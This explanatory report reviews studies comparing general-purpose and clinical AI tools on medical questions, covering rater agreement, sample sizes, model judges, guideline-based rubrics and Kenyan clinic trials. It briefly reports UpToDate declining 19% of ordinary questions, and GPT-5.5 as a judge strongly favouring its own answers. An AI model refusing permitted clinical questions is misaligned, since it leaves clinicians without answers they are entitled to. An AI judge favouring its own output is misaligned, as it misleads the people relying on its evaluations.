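The general-purpose models scored highest. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.27 for Google's summaries, 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All twelve clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

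Later that month, Feng and colleagues found the reverse when 149 physicians compared pairs of answers. The 620 questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June, and a model lightly reworded them to protect privacy. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference (wins minus losses, in percentage points) of 24.7, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. Many of the physicians' preferences were mild, and OpenEvidence's figure fell to 9.6 when only "much better" counted as a win.

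Clinical tools also did better on NOHARM, though its specialists rated possible actions in advance rather than comparing whole answers. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. The differences among the four clinical tools could be due to chance.

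| | NYU | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 from clinicians using NYU's internal GPT | 620 from doctors using OpenEvidence | 100 cases from doctors' messages to Stanford specialists |
| Raters | 12, with three per answer | 149, with about two ratings per question | 29, with three per action |
| Match to specialty | None reported | Rater's specialty matched the question | At least two of the three were specialists |
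| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 models, including GPT-5.5 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate, February 2026 | OpenEvidence, June 2026 | OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, May to June 2026 |
| Which did better | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |
| Possible conflicts | OpenEvidence says the team wanted to build a competing product | OpenEvidence supplied questions, ran the survey and paid raters | Companies decided whether to give full access |

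### The dispute over the NYU study

The study also tested the systems on 500 licensing-exam questions from the public MedQA set and 500 HealthBench conversations. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On MedQA, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

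Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a LinkedIn post in which OpenEvidence attacked these two tests. OpenEvidence argued that general-purpose models had seen the questions and answers during training, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style. It gave an example where its answer scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that the models that grade HealthBench answers "tend to reward family resemblance".

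These are good objections to the public tests. After a reviewer raised a similar concern, the researchers replaced their single judge, GPT-4.1, with a majority vote of three models, but those three were also the general-purpose models being compared. The researchers had collected some of the clinical tools' answers between September and November 2025, while the general-purpose models' answers dated from February 2026, so part of the gap may reflect a few months of progress.

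OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer in July that he would give researchers access only if they used no multiple-choice benchmarks. But by September the company had a model with a perfect score on MedQA, which is multiple-choice, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). OpenEvidence released three new production models at the same time, so none of the three evaluations describes its current product.

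The objection about training data doesn't apply to the 100 clinicians' questions, which were never public. OpenEvidence complained, correctly, that the researchers added this test only after peer review. The first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only the public tests. But a reviewer had asked for blinded physicians, and adding them improved the study. The researchers now treat the panel as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

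OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. Spichak reports the company's claim that the NYU team asked for access to OpenEvidence to power a competing in-house product, that the company refused, and that "this paper coincidentally appeared". The company asked the journal to retract the study and apologise. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the hospital require.

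Even if the allegation were true, it would not explain why twelve blinded raters preferred the general-purpose models, though it would matter more for the choice of questions. OpenEvidence says the researchers were not open about how they selected the 100 questions, and UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers say they sampled clinicians' queries, but they have published only examples. Releasing the full set, with anything that could identify a patient removed, would let others check this.

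Feng and colleagues released their questions, answers and ratings, but OpenEvidence had more control over their study. It approached them three days after the NYU paper appeared, according to Palmer, and their results came out less than two weeks later. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis plan in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis but can't correct for any bias in who took part. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Those with OpenEvidence accounts gave it a win difference of 33.8 on accuracy, compared with 22.6 among the rest, so familiarity may have increased its lead but doesn't account for all of it.

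### Why the rankings differ

In both June studies, the questions came from users of the type of product that won. Doctors may take different problems to different tools. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians tended to ask short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence sample were far longer. NOHARM avoids this problem because its questions came from messages between doctors.

The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also showed physicians 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, with a smaller win difference of 14.1. In the NYU study, the model judges put OpenEvidence 25 points below GPT on HealthBench. The versions differed, but the method of marking probably matters too.

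The way researchers accessed the clinical tools may have affected the results. The NYU team had to type each question into a website. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API, which lets a program submit questions directly, partly to avoid formatting problems from copying answers off a web page. Wu and colleagues tried both methods on some clinical products, and the API results were better every time. They ran the two tests on different dates, so updates to the products could also explain the difference. If the access method was the cause, the NYU study may have underrated what the clinical tools can do, but it tested the version that most doctors see.

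The two studies also rated different qualities, which favoured different systems. Clarity was one of NYU's four scales, and OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 on it. If the overall score is the plain mean of the four, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues had no clarity scale, and two of their five questions were about sources and how easily a doctor could verify the answer, which suits a tool built around medical literature.

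The NYU researchers' error table in the *Peer Review File* casts doubt on their conclusion that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication and not knowledge. The table sorts the comments that raters left on low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence's answers drew 13 comments about disorganised writing, but also 12 about omitting something critical to safety, while each general-purpose model drew 2 to 4 comments about such omissions. Comments were optional, so the counts are only a rough guide.

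Refusals may explain much of UpToDate's low score. It declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%. The researchers excluded refusals when they classified low-scoring answers, which suggests that refusals usually scored low. If refusals averaged 1.5, UpToDate's remaining answers would have averaged about 3.56, roughly level with the general-purpose models. A hospital that prefers a refusal to a poor answer could reasonably rank UpToDate much higher than the panel did.

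Matching raters to specialties helps them judge accuracy, because a kidney specialist is more likely than a surgeon to notice a wrong dose for failing kidneys. But the typical reader of the advice isn't a specialist in its subject. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a *JAMA* study of 271 million questions to the tool of that name, reports that 35% to 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their field, depending on their specialty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching may make the ratings of clinical usefulness worse.

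The evidence that clinical tools give more complete and safer plans is somewhat stronger than the evidence against it, because NOHARM did not take its questions from either clinical tools or general-purpose models. I would not use it to rank individual products, because GPT-5.5 came last in Feng and colleagues' comparison but had the lowest rate of severe errors among the general-purpose models in NOHARM.

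### Agreement on systems and on answers

The NYU panel's agreement looks strong or weak depending on the statistic. *Kendall's W* measures how far raters put the systems in the same order. For *m* raters and *n* systems,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where *S* is found by adding up each system's ranks, subtracting the average total from each sum, and adding the squares of the differences. W is 1 if every rater gives the same order and 0 if the rank totals are all equal. The NYU panel's W was 0.651, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.62 between any two clinicians. Agreement that strong is very unlikely to arise by chance.

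*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement on individual answers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random among the answers. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The NYU panel's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the scale, yet two ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time.

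The last two figures are compatible because most ratings were high. Suppose each clinician rated the answers at random, without reading them, giving 60% a 4, 30% a 3, 8% a 2 and 2% a 1. The average would be 3.48, close to the real ones, and any two ratings would be within one point of each other 87% of the time. Alpha would be about 0 because the ratings would be unrelated to the answers. Agreement within one point is therefore weak evidence of reliability on a four-point scale when most answers score 3 or 4.

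W can still be high because it depends on averages. Each clinician gave about 150 ratings, or roughly 25 per system. If one clinician's ratings of a system have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.14. The general-purpose models scored about 0.35 points higher than the clinical tools, so averages would usually show the difference, though single ratings often would not. W is also unaffected by how strict each clinician is. A clinician who marks everything a point lower than her colleagues lowers alpha but can still put the systems in the same order.

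The panel therefore shows fairly reliably which systems these clinicians prefer, but not which answers are bad. W also can't show that the preference is medically sound, since all twelve might simply like well-organised text.

The agreement figure for safety doesn't show whether clinicians flagged the same answers as harmful. The researchers report 0.86 on a statistic called PABAK. With two categories, PABAK is twice the share of matching ratings minus 1, so two raters matched 93% of the time. But two raters who each flagged 3.6% of answers at random would also match 93% of the time, because both would usually flag nothing.

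Feng and colleagues also found limited agreement between physicians. When two physicians compared the same two answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the higher figures "moderate to high", but researchers usually call that range fair. Although 149 physicians took part, each question received an average of 1.9 ratings, spread over six possible pairs of systems, so few of them judged any one answer.

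### How many raters are enough?

The *Spearman–Brown formula* estimates how reliable the average of several ratings is:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where *r* is the reliability of one rating and *k* is the number of raters. A reliability of 0.35 means that if two separate panels of the same size rated the same answers, their average ratings would have a correlation of about 0.35.

The NYU panel's alpha can stand in for *r*. At 0.15, the middle of alpha's range, a panel of three raters has a reliability of about 0.35, and a panel of twelve about 0.68. A panel needs about 23 raters to reach 0.80, a common target.

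| Reliability of one rating | Three raters | Twelve raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 36 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 16 |

This is an approximation, because alpha is not exactly the reliability that the formula requires, and the formula assumes that raters are equally good and make independent errors. Only three clinicians rated each NYU answer, so the column for twelve raters is hypothetical.

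The assumption most likely to fail is that raters make errors independently, since they may all miss the same obscure kidney-related limit on a drug. A panel of 23 family doctors could then be highly reliable but wrong, and adding one pharmacist who checks the label would be more useful than adding another 20 doctors who don't.

How many clinicians should rate each answer depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare systems or check individual answers for danger. With 1,800 ratings for six systems, a team could have three clinicians rate each answer to 100 questions or one clinician rate each answer to 300. The second plan usually ranks the systems more precisely because it covers more questions with the same number of ratings. But it is a poor way to find out whether a particular answer is dangerous, since each answer gets only one opinion.

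### Errors too rare for the panel to see

Suppose a panel reads 100 answers from a system and finds no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{100}$. This equals 5% when *p* is about 2.95%, so a true rate of nearly 3% is still compatible with finding none. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* answers without a severe error is 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 such answers.

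That calculation assumes the raters catch every severe error. If they catch half, the upper limit roughly doubles to 6%, and the range would then include the highest severe-error rate among NOHARM's clinical tools.

The NYU researchers found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or hallucinations. With only 100 questions, this is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe. If two tools had severe error rates of 2.9% and 5.4%, a study would need about 1,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the tools answered separate sets of questions. Using the same questions for both would probably reduce that number, but 100 would still be too few to rely on.

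Rare errors matter because doctors use these tools so often. Doctors submit more than a million questions to OpenEvidence each day, according to Feng and colleagues. If one answer in a thousand contained a severe error, that would mean about 1,000 such answers daily, yet a test of 100 answers would have a 90% chance of including none.

### Marking one sentence at a time

Giving raters a narrower task may also improve agreement. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* on 100 patient questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians took part, and three rated each answer. Each physician rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, for correctness, relevance and whether the text communicates risks.

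| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would choose each category equally often. Rating individual sentences improved agreement on correctness but made it much worse on relevance, which depends on the whole answer. The gain for risks is doubtful, because agreement fell to 0.27 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into a single verdict on each answer.

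The Randolph's kappa of 0.90 for correctness doesn't show that physicians can agree on which sentences are wrong, because they judged nearly all the sentences correct. If each rater marked 97% of sentences correct at random, kappa would be about 0.91. The 0.90 also isn't comparable with NYU's alpha, which adjusts for how often raters use each score.

There is better evidence that marking answers sentence by sentence reduces a bias against short answers. The physicians' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when raters judged each sentence. Raters judging whole answers may have marked short ones down for containing little, even when everything in them was true. But they may also have noticed omissions that can't be seen in any single sentence.

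Sentence-level marking took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Bologna and colleagues recommend rating three randomly chosen sentences, which gave similar average scores with about half the effort. This is sensible for comparing systems but risky for finding dangerous answers. The wrong nitrofurantoin answer has five sentences, and a random sample of three would miss the one about her kidneys 40% of the time. The researchers also caution that errors can lie between sentences, as with dosages. Sentence-by-sentence methods also handle omissions poorly, because a missing warning has no sentence to mark.

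The study used older models, and the researchers recruited the six physicians through a freelance site and could not fully verify their credentials. A useful follow-up would insert known dose errors into the answers and count how many of them the raters catch under each method.

### Can model judges widen the panel?

Whether a model's verdict can replace a clinician's depends on the task. In NOHARM, the grader agreed with physicians as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. Replacing the model that reviewed the grader's marks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed the result (a kappa of 0.82 instead of 0.80). However, the grader only had to match a plan to a list of actions that specialists had already rated.

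Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the harder job of judging the same pairs of answers as the physicians, on the same five qualities and without a rubric. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the rest of the ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy.

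These correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement. With only four systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by a third of a point. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were less than a point apart on a 200-point scale, so a judge that reversed them would get a much lower tau because of a difference that the physicians couldn't detect either. The researchers also ran the judges with minimal reasoning, and a better setup might improve their agreement with the physicians. These limitations don't explain GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers as easily, because the physicians ranked it last on every quality.

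The three judges' joint ranking had an average tau of −0.07, worse than Gemini's or Claude's alone. A strong bias in one of three judges can outweigh the other two.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five smaller models to score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. Their scores differed widely. On social harm, such as stereotyping, Gemma 3 gave scores about twice the jury's average. On harm from false or incomplete information, Qwen2.5-Coder gave less than half the average. The researchers took the median of the five scores, which limits the influence of any one extreme score but doesn't help when most of the models miss the same error.

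Their jury flagged 13.4% of the answers to MedQA questions as critical. No physician checked these verdicts, so the figure can't be taken as the rate of unsafe answers. The researchers suspect that one of their own worked examples is a false alarm. The system also counted scores of 0.4 or higher as critical, although the instructions told jurors to treat scores up to 0.5 as acceptable.

A jury like this could still help choose which answers clinicians should read first. The clinicians would also need to read a random sample of the answers that no model flagged, because any error that all the models miss would be among them.

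## How do panel verdicts compare with guidelines, trials and patient outcomes?

Panel members can agree and still be wrong, because they may all have learned the same mistaken practice. Checking their verdict requires an outside standard, such as a guideline, a trial or a record of patient outcomes, though each has its own weaknesses. The best evidence on how these standards relate to panel verdicts comes from a group of clinics in Kenya.

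### Why medicine ranks trials above experts

*Expertise in evidence-based medicine* traces the ranking to a 1992 article that launched the evidence-based medicine movement. The article gave more weight to clinical research and less to intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from how the body works. Textbooks often draw the ranking as a pyramid, with randomized trials and systematic reviews of them at the top and expert opinion near the bottom.

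A doctor's experience has no comparison group. A doctor who gives a drug to 50 patients sees how they do, but not how they would have done without it. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large enough difference in outcomes between the groups is probably due to the drug.

In a well-known case, a trial overturned expert practice on heart-rhythm drugs. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death. Doctors often treated them with drugs that suppress the extra beats, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The treatment seemed sound, since removing a cause of death should prevent deaths.

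*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested this. The drugs stopped or greatly reduced extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who first tried them, and the researchers randomized those 1,727 to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial.

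Every randomized patient had responded well on a heart monitor, so a cardiologist checking the recording would have seen a success. The deaths might not have changed her mind, because with 50 such patients she would have seen about four in ten months instead of one or two, and some heart attack survivors die anyway. A panel of cardiologists in 1988 might well have given full marks to an answer that recommended flecainide at the usual dose.

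CAST is one of many trials that have contradicted an established medical practice. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted 396 of these "medical reversals". The count doesn't show what share of medical practice is wrong, because researchers have more reason to test practices that someone already doubts.

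Experts can also be slow to recommend treatments that work. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* describes a 1992 study by Antman and colleagues, who compared 30 years of expert reviews and textbook chapters on heart attacks with the trial results available at the time. More than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs until 13 years after the combined trials could have shown they worked. The comparison is a little unfair because few people were combining trials this way during most of those years. But a rubric based on those experts' advice would have treated a life-saving drug as unnecessary.

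### The case for tying rubrics to guidelines

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that because HealthBench's criteria come from doctors' judgment, they can turn regional habits and individual doctors' quirks into a standard. An automated grader, they add, can introduce its own biases. They are particularly concerned about Africa, because local guidelines there may differ from what the criteria require and HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases.

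One proposed alternative is to base the reward on clinical guidelines that use GRADE, a widely used system that rates the certainty of evidence from high to very low. Each criterion would link to a dated version of a guideline, and criteria with better evidence would count for more. An override would apply when the guideline doesn't suit a patient's circumstances, and later information about outcomes would be used to update the scores. This is a proposal, so it doesn't show that a model trained this way would give better advice.

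*GAPS* (2025) makes much the same criticism and puts part of the idea into practice. It automatically generates positive and negative criteria from guidelines and related evidence, so a reader can trace each criterion to a source. HealthBench shows how many points a criterion is worth, such as 7, but doesn't give the reason for that number.

Graded evidence could also help detect false confidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise research, includes a criterion for whether an answer's wording matches the GRADE rating of the evidence. Answers should use plain statements for high-certainty evidence, "probably" or "likely" for moderate certainty, and "may" or "might" for low certainty. An answer that states a low-certainty finding as fact would fail, even if the finding later proved correct. The benchmark also deducts points for refusing a harmless question,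 so a model can't do well just by declining to answer. Its criteria are still drafts awaiting review by physicians, so this method also relies partly on physicians' opinions.

### Why guidelines are an imperfect standard

Guidelines also contain a great deal of expert opinion. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the organisations that write guidelines use expert opinion, mainly where evidence is lacking. GRADE doesn't recognise expert opinion as a separate kind of evidence, but 42% of the organisations that use GRADE still rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce. A recommendation that is really the panel's judgment may then carry a label such as "low certainty".

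Even in cardiology, which has many large trials, guideline recommendations often rest on weak evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reviewed 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found that only 14.1% of their recommendations had the highest level of evidence, while 46.0% had the lowest, level C. The review describes level C as expert opinion, but the European definition also includes small studies and registries, so the share based on opinion alone is probably below 46.0%. The guidelines gave their strongest endorsement to 48.9% of recommendations, and at most 29% of those could have had the highest level of evidence.

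The share was lower in infectious disease. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* examined 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion and found that 448 of their 1,465 recommendations were based on it or on a level of evidence that included it.

Giving more points to criteria with better evidence could therefore leave too few for monitoring and follow-up. Nagavci and colleagues give the example of a guideline whose first-choice treatment has direct evidence from comparative studies, while its advice on timing or monitoring rests only on judgment. A rubric weighted by evidence would give most points to the treatment and few to monitoring. But most of the severe errors in NOHARM, the harm benchmark described earlier, were omissions, and many of the omissions it recorded concerned counselling and follow-up. A criterion's weight should depend on how much harm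 an error would do, as well as on the quality of the evidence.

Guidelines also go out of date. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites research in which about 20% of recommendations were out of date within three years. Linking each criterion to a dated version of its guideline would show reviewers which criteria they need to check.

The most serious objection concerns patients with several illnesses. More than half of people aged 65 or over in the UK have at least two long-term conditions, according to *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*. Trials often exclude such people. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of 305 trials, half of which excluded more than three-quarters of the people who had the condition. *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple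 long-term conditions* reports that when Hughes and colleagues applied five British guidelines to two hypothetical patients, following the guidelines strictly led to adverse outcomes.

Advice that follows guidelines isn't always safe in real clinics either. In the analysis of 1,469 Kenyan clinic visits described earlier, the AI's recommendations matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, according to Kucharski. But reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits. If both figures count visits, the advice must have matched the guidelines in at least about 100 of those 115. The reviewers may have judged whether the advice as a whole matched, in which case one harmful recommendation wouldn't necessarily have changed the rating.

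Mutisya and colleagues' override is meant for patients whom the guideline doesn't fit, but deciding when it applies again takes expert judgment. The sensible compromise is to use guidelines for criteria backed by strong evidence and to label the rest as opinion. An evaluator could then report a separate score for each.

### Kenyan physicians rate models above doctors

The Kenyan research allows a more direct comparison because it includes panel ratings of both written answers and real care, as well as patient outcomes. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used short case descriptions (vignettes) written by Kenyan nurses. Five models and 51 Kenyan doctors advised on the cases as if a nurse had asked for help. Six experienced family physicians then rated the answers to 507 of the cases,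 without knowing who or what had written them. Higher scores are better on every scale in the table.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
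| Little unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

These gaps are very large, even for 2025 models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. But the doctors were mostly junior, and 27 of the 51 had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because such doctors often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics, so the comparison is realistic but is weak evidence about senior doctors. The doctors also wrote by hand, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per case. The typed copies probably still read like hurried notes, which could have lowered their ratings and revealed who wrote them.

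### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

A good answer to a vignette may not improve care, because a clinician has to read it and act on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced, to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if all is well, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to follow it.

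From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The raters saw only the notes, which by the end were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the officers' note-taking rather than their care. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, the drop in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because officers had learned to write notes that a language model would rate well. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

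Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of those without the tool and 50% of those with it. Only about 4% of patients reported a week later that they had not improved. If the ratings are right, most of these errors can't have affected how patients felt by then. The raters may have been too strict, the errors may matter only later, or the patients may have had illnesses that clear up by themselves.

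Patients' behaviour isn't a reliable guide to good care either. Those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients who expected medicine were satisfied when they got it. Judging the clinics by how many patients sought care elsewhere would therefore have rewarded inappropriate prescriptions.

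### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a nearly identical version of the tool at 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Like the vignette panel, its expert panel had six Kenyan family physicians, five women and one man, with 10 to 16 years of experience, so the two panels were probably the same people.

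The panel approved of the tool. Of 1,000 outputs with red alerts, the physicians rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so. They rated 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and the other 40 neutral. They also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better-rated treatment plan were 1.71 times as high in the AI group, with a 95% interval of 1.25 to 2.34. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

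The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from the panel reviewed each reported problem without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. The outcome therefore also depended partly on the panel's judgment, but the physicians were judging what had happened to the patient as well as what the officer had written.

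| Result | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Better-rated treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use | – | – | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The ratings of the notes clearly improved, but the trial didn't find a clear improvement in patient outcomes or antibiotic use. The ratings call for caution partly because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. When the panel rated a treatment plan highly, it may have been rating GPT-4o's text again, without knowing whether the patient received that treatment.

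### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the control group. The raw odds ratio is 1.08, slightly in favour of working without AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, it is 0.77, in favour of AI.

The likely reason is that the trial randomized officers, not patients, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the AI group's overall results will look worse even if the tool helps.

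The next table uses the real patient numbers from those two clinics but invented failure rates. In this example, the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic.

| | Patients without AI | Failure rate | Patients with AI | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4.0% | 1,088 | 3.0% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1.0% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both clinics | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic with more failures. This is Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids it by comparing officers at the same clinic.

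Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately. The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but the result deserves less confidence because it changed direction after adjustment. More patients also dropped out of contact in the AI group (61, against 29), which matters a little because each group had only about 100 failures.

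Neither figure rules out an effect of the tool. The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool would prevent roughly 2,000 failures annually if that estimate held for every visit.

### Rare failures and ignored advice

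Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That is a lot to expect of a tool that only gives advice. The approximate number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is

$$N = 2D \times 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with the tool. *D* allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, and the trial's planners set it at 1.5. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

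| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of treatment failures prevented | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,000 |
| A quarter prevented | 2.0% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| A tenth prevented | 2.0% | 1.8% | 219,000 |
| A quarter of hospitalisations and deaths prevented | 0.4% | 0.3% | 164,000 |

These numbers don't allow for patients who drop out, but the trial's own target of 9,000 did. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospitalisation and death, would take more than 100,000 patients. The last row shows why so many would be needed. They decided not to extend the trial.

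Officers also ignored much of the advice. Among the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, they followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. If following the advice would halve treatment failures, but officers followed it in only 40% of the cases where it matters, the overall failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. A trial would need about 52,000 patients to detect that drop, compared with 7,000 if officers followed the advice in all of those cases.

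In the earlier study, Penda coached officers and showed them how often they left a red alert unresolved. By the end, 20% of visits in the AI group had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts. The trial added no such incentives, so it is a better test of what happens when a clinic simply switches the tool on than of what the advice could achieve.

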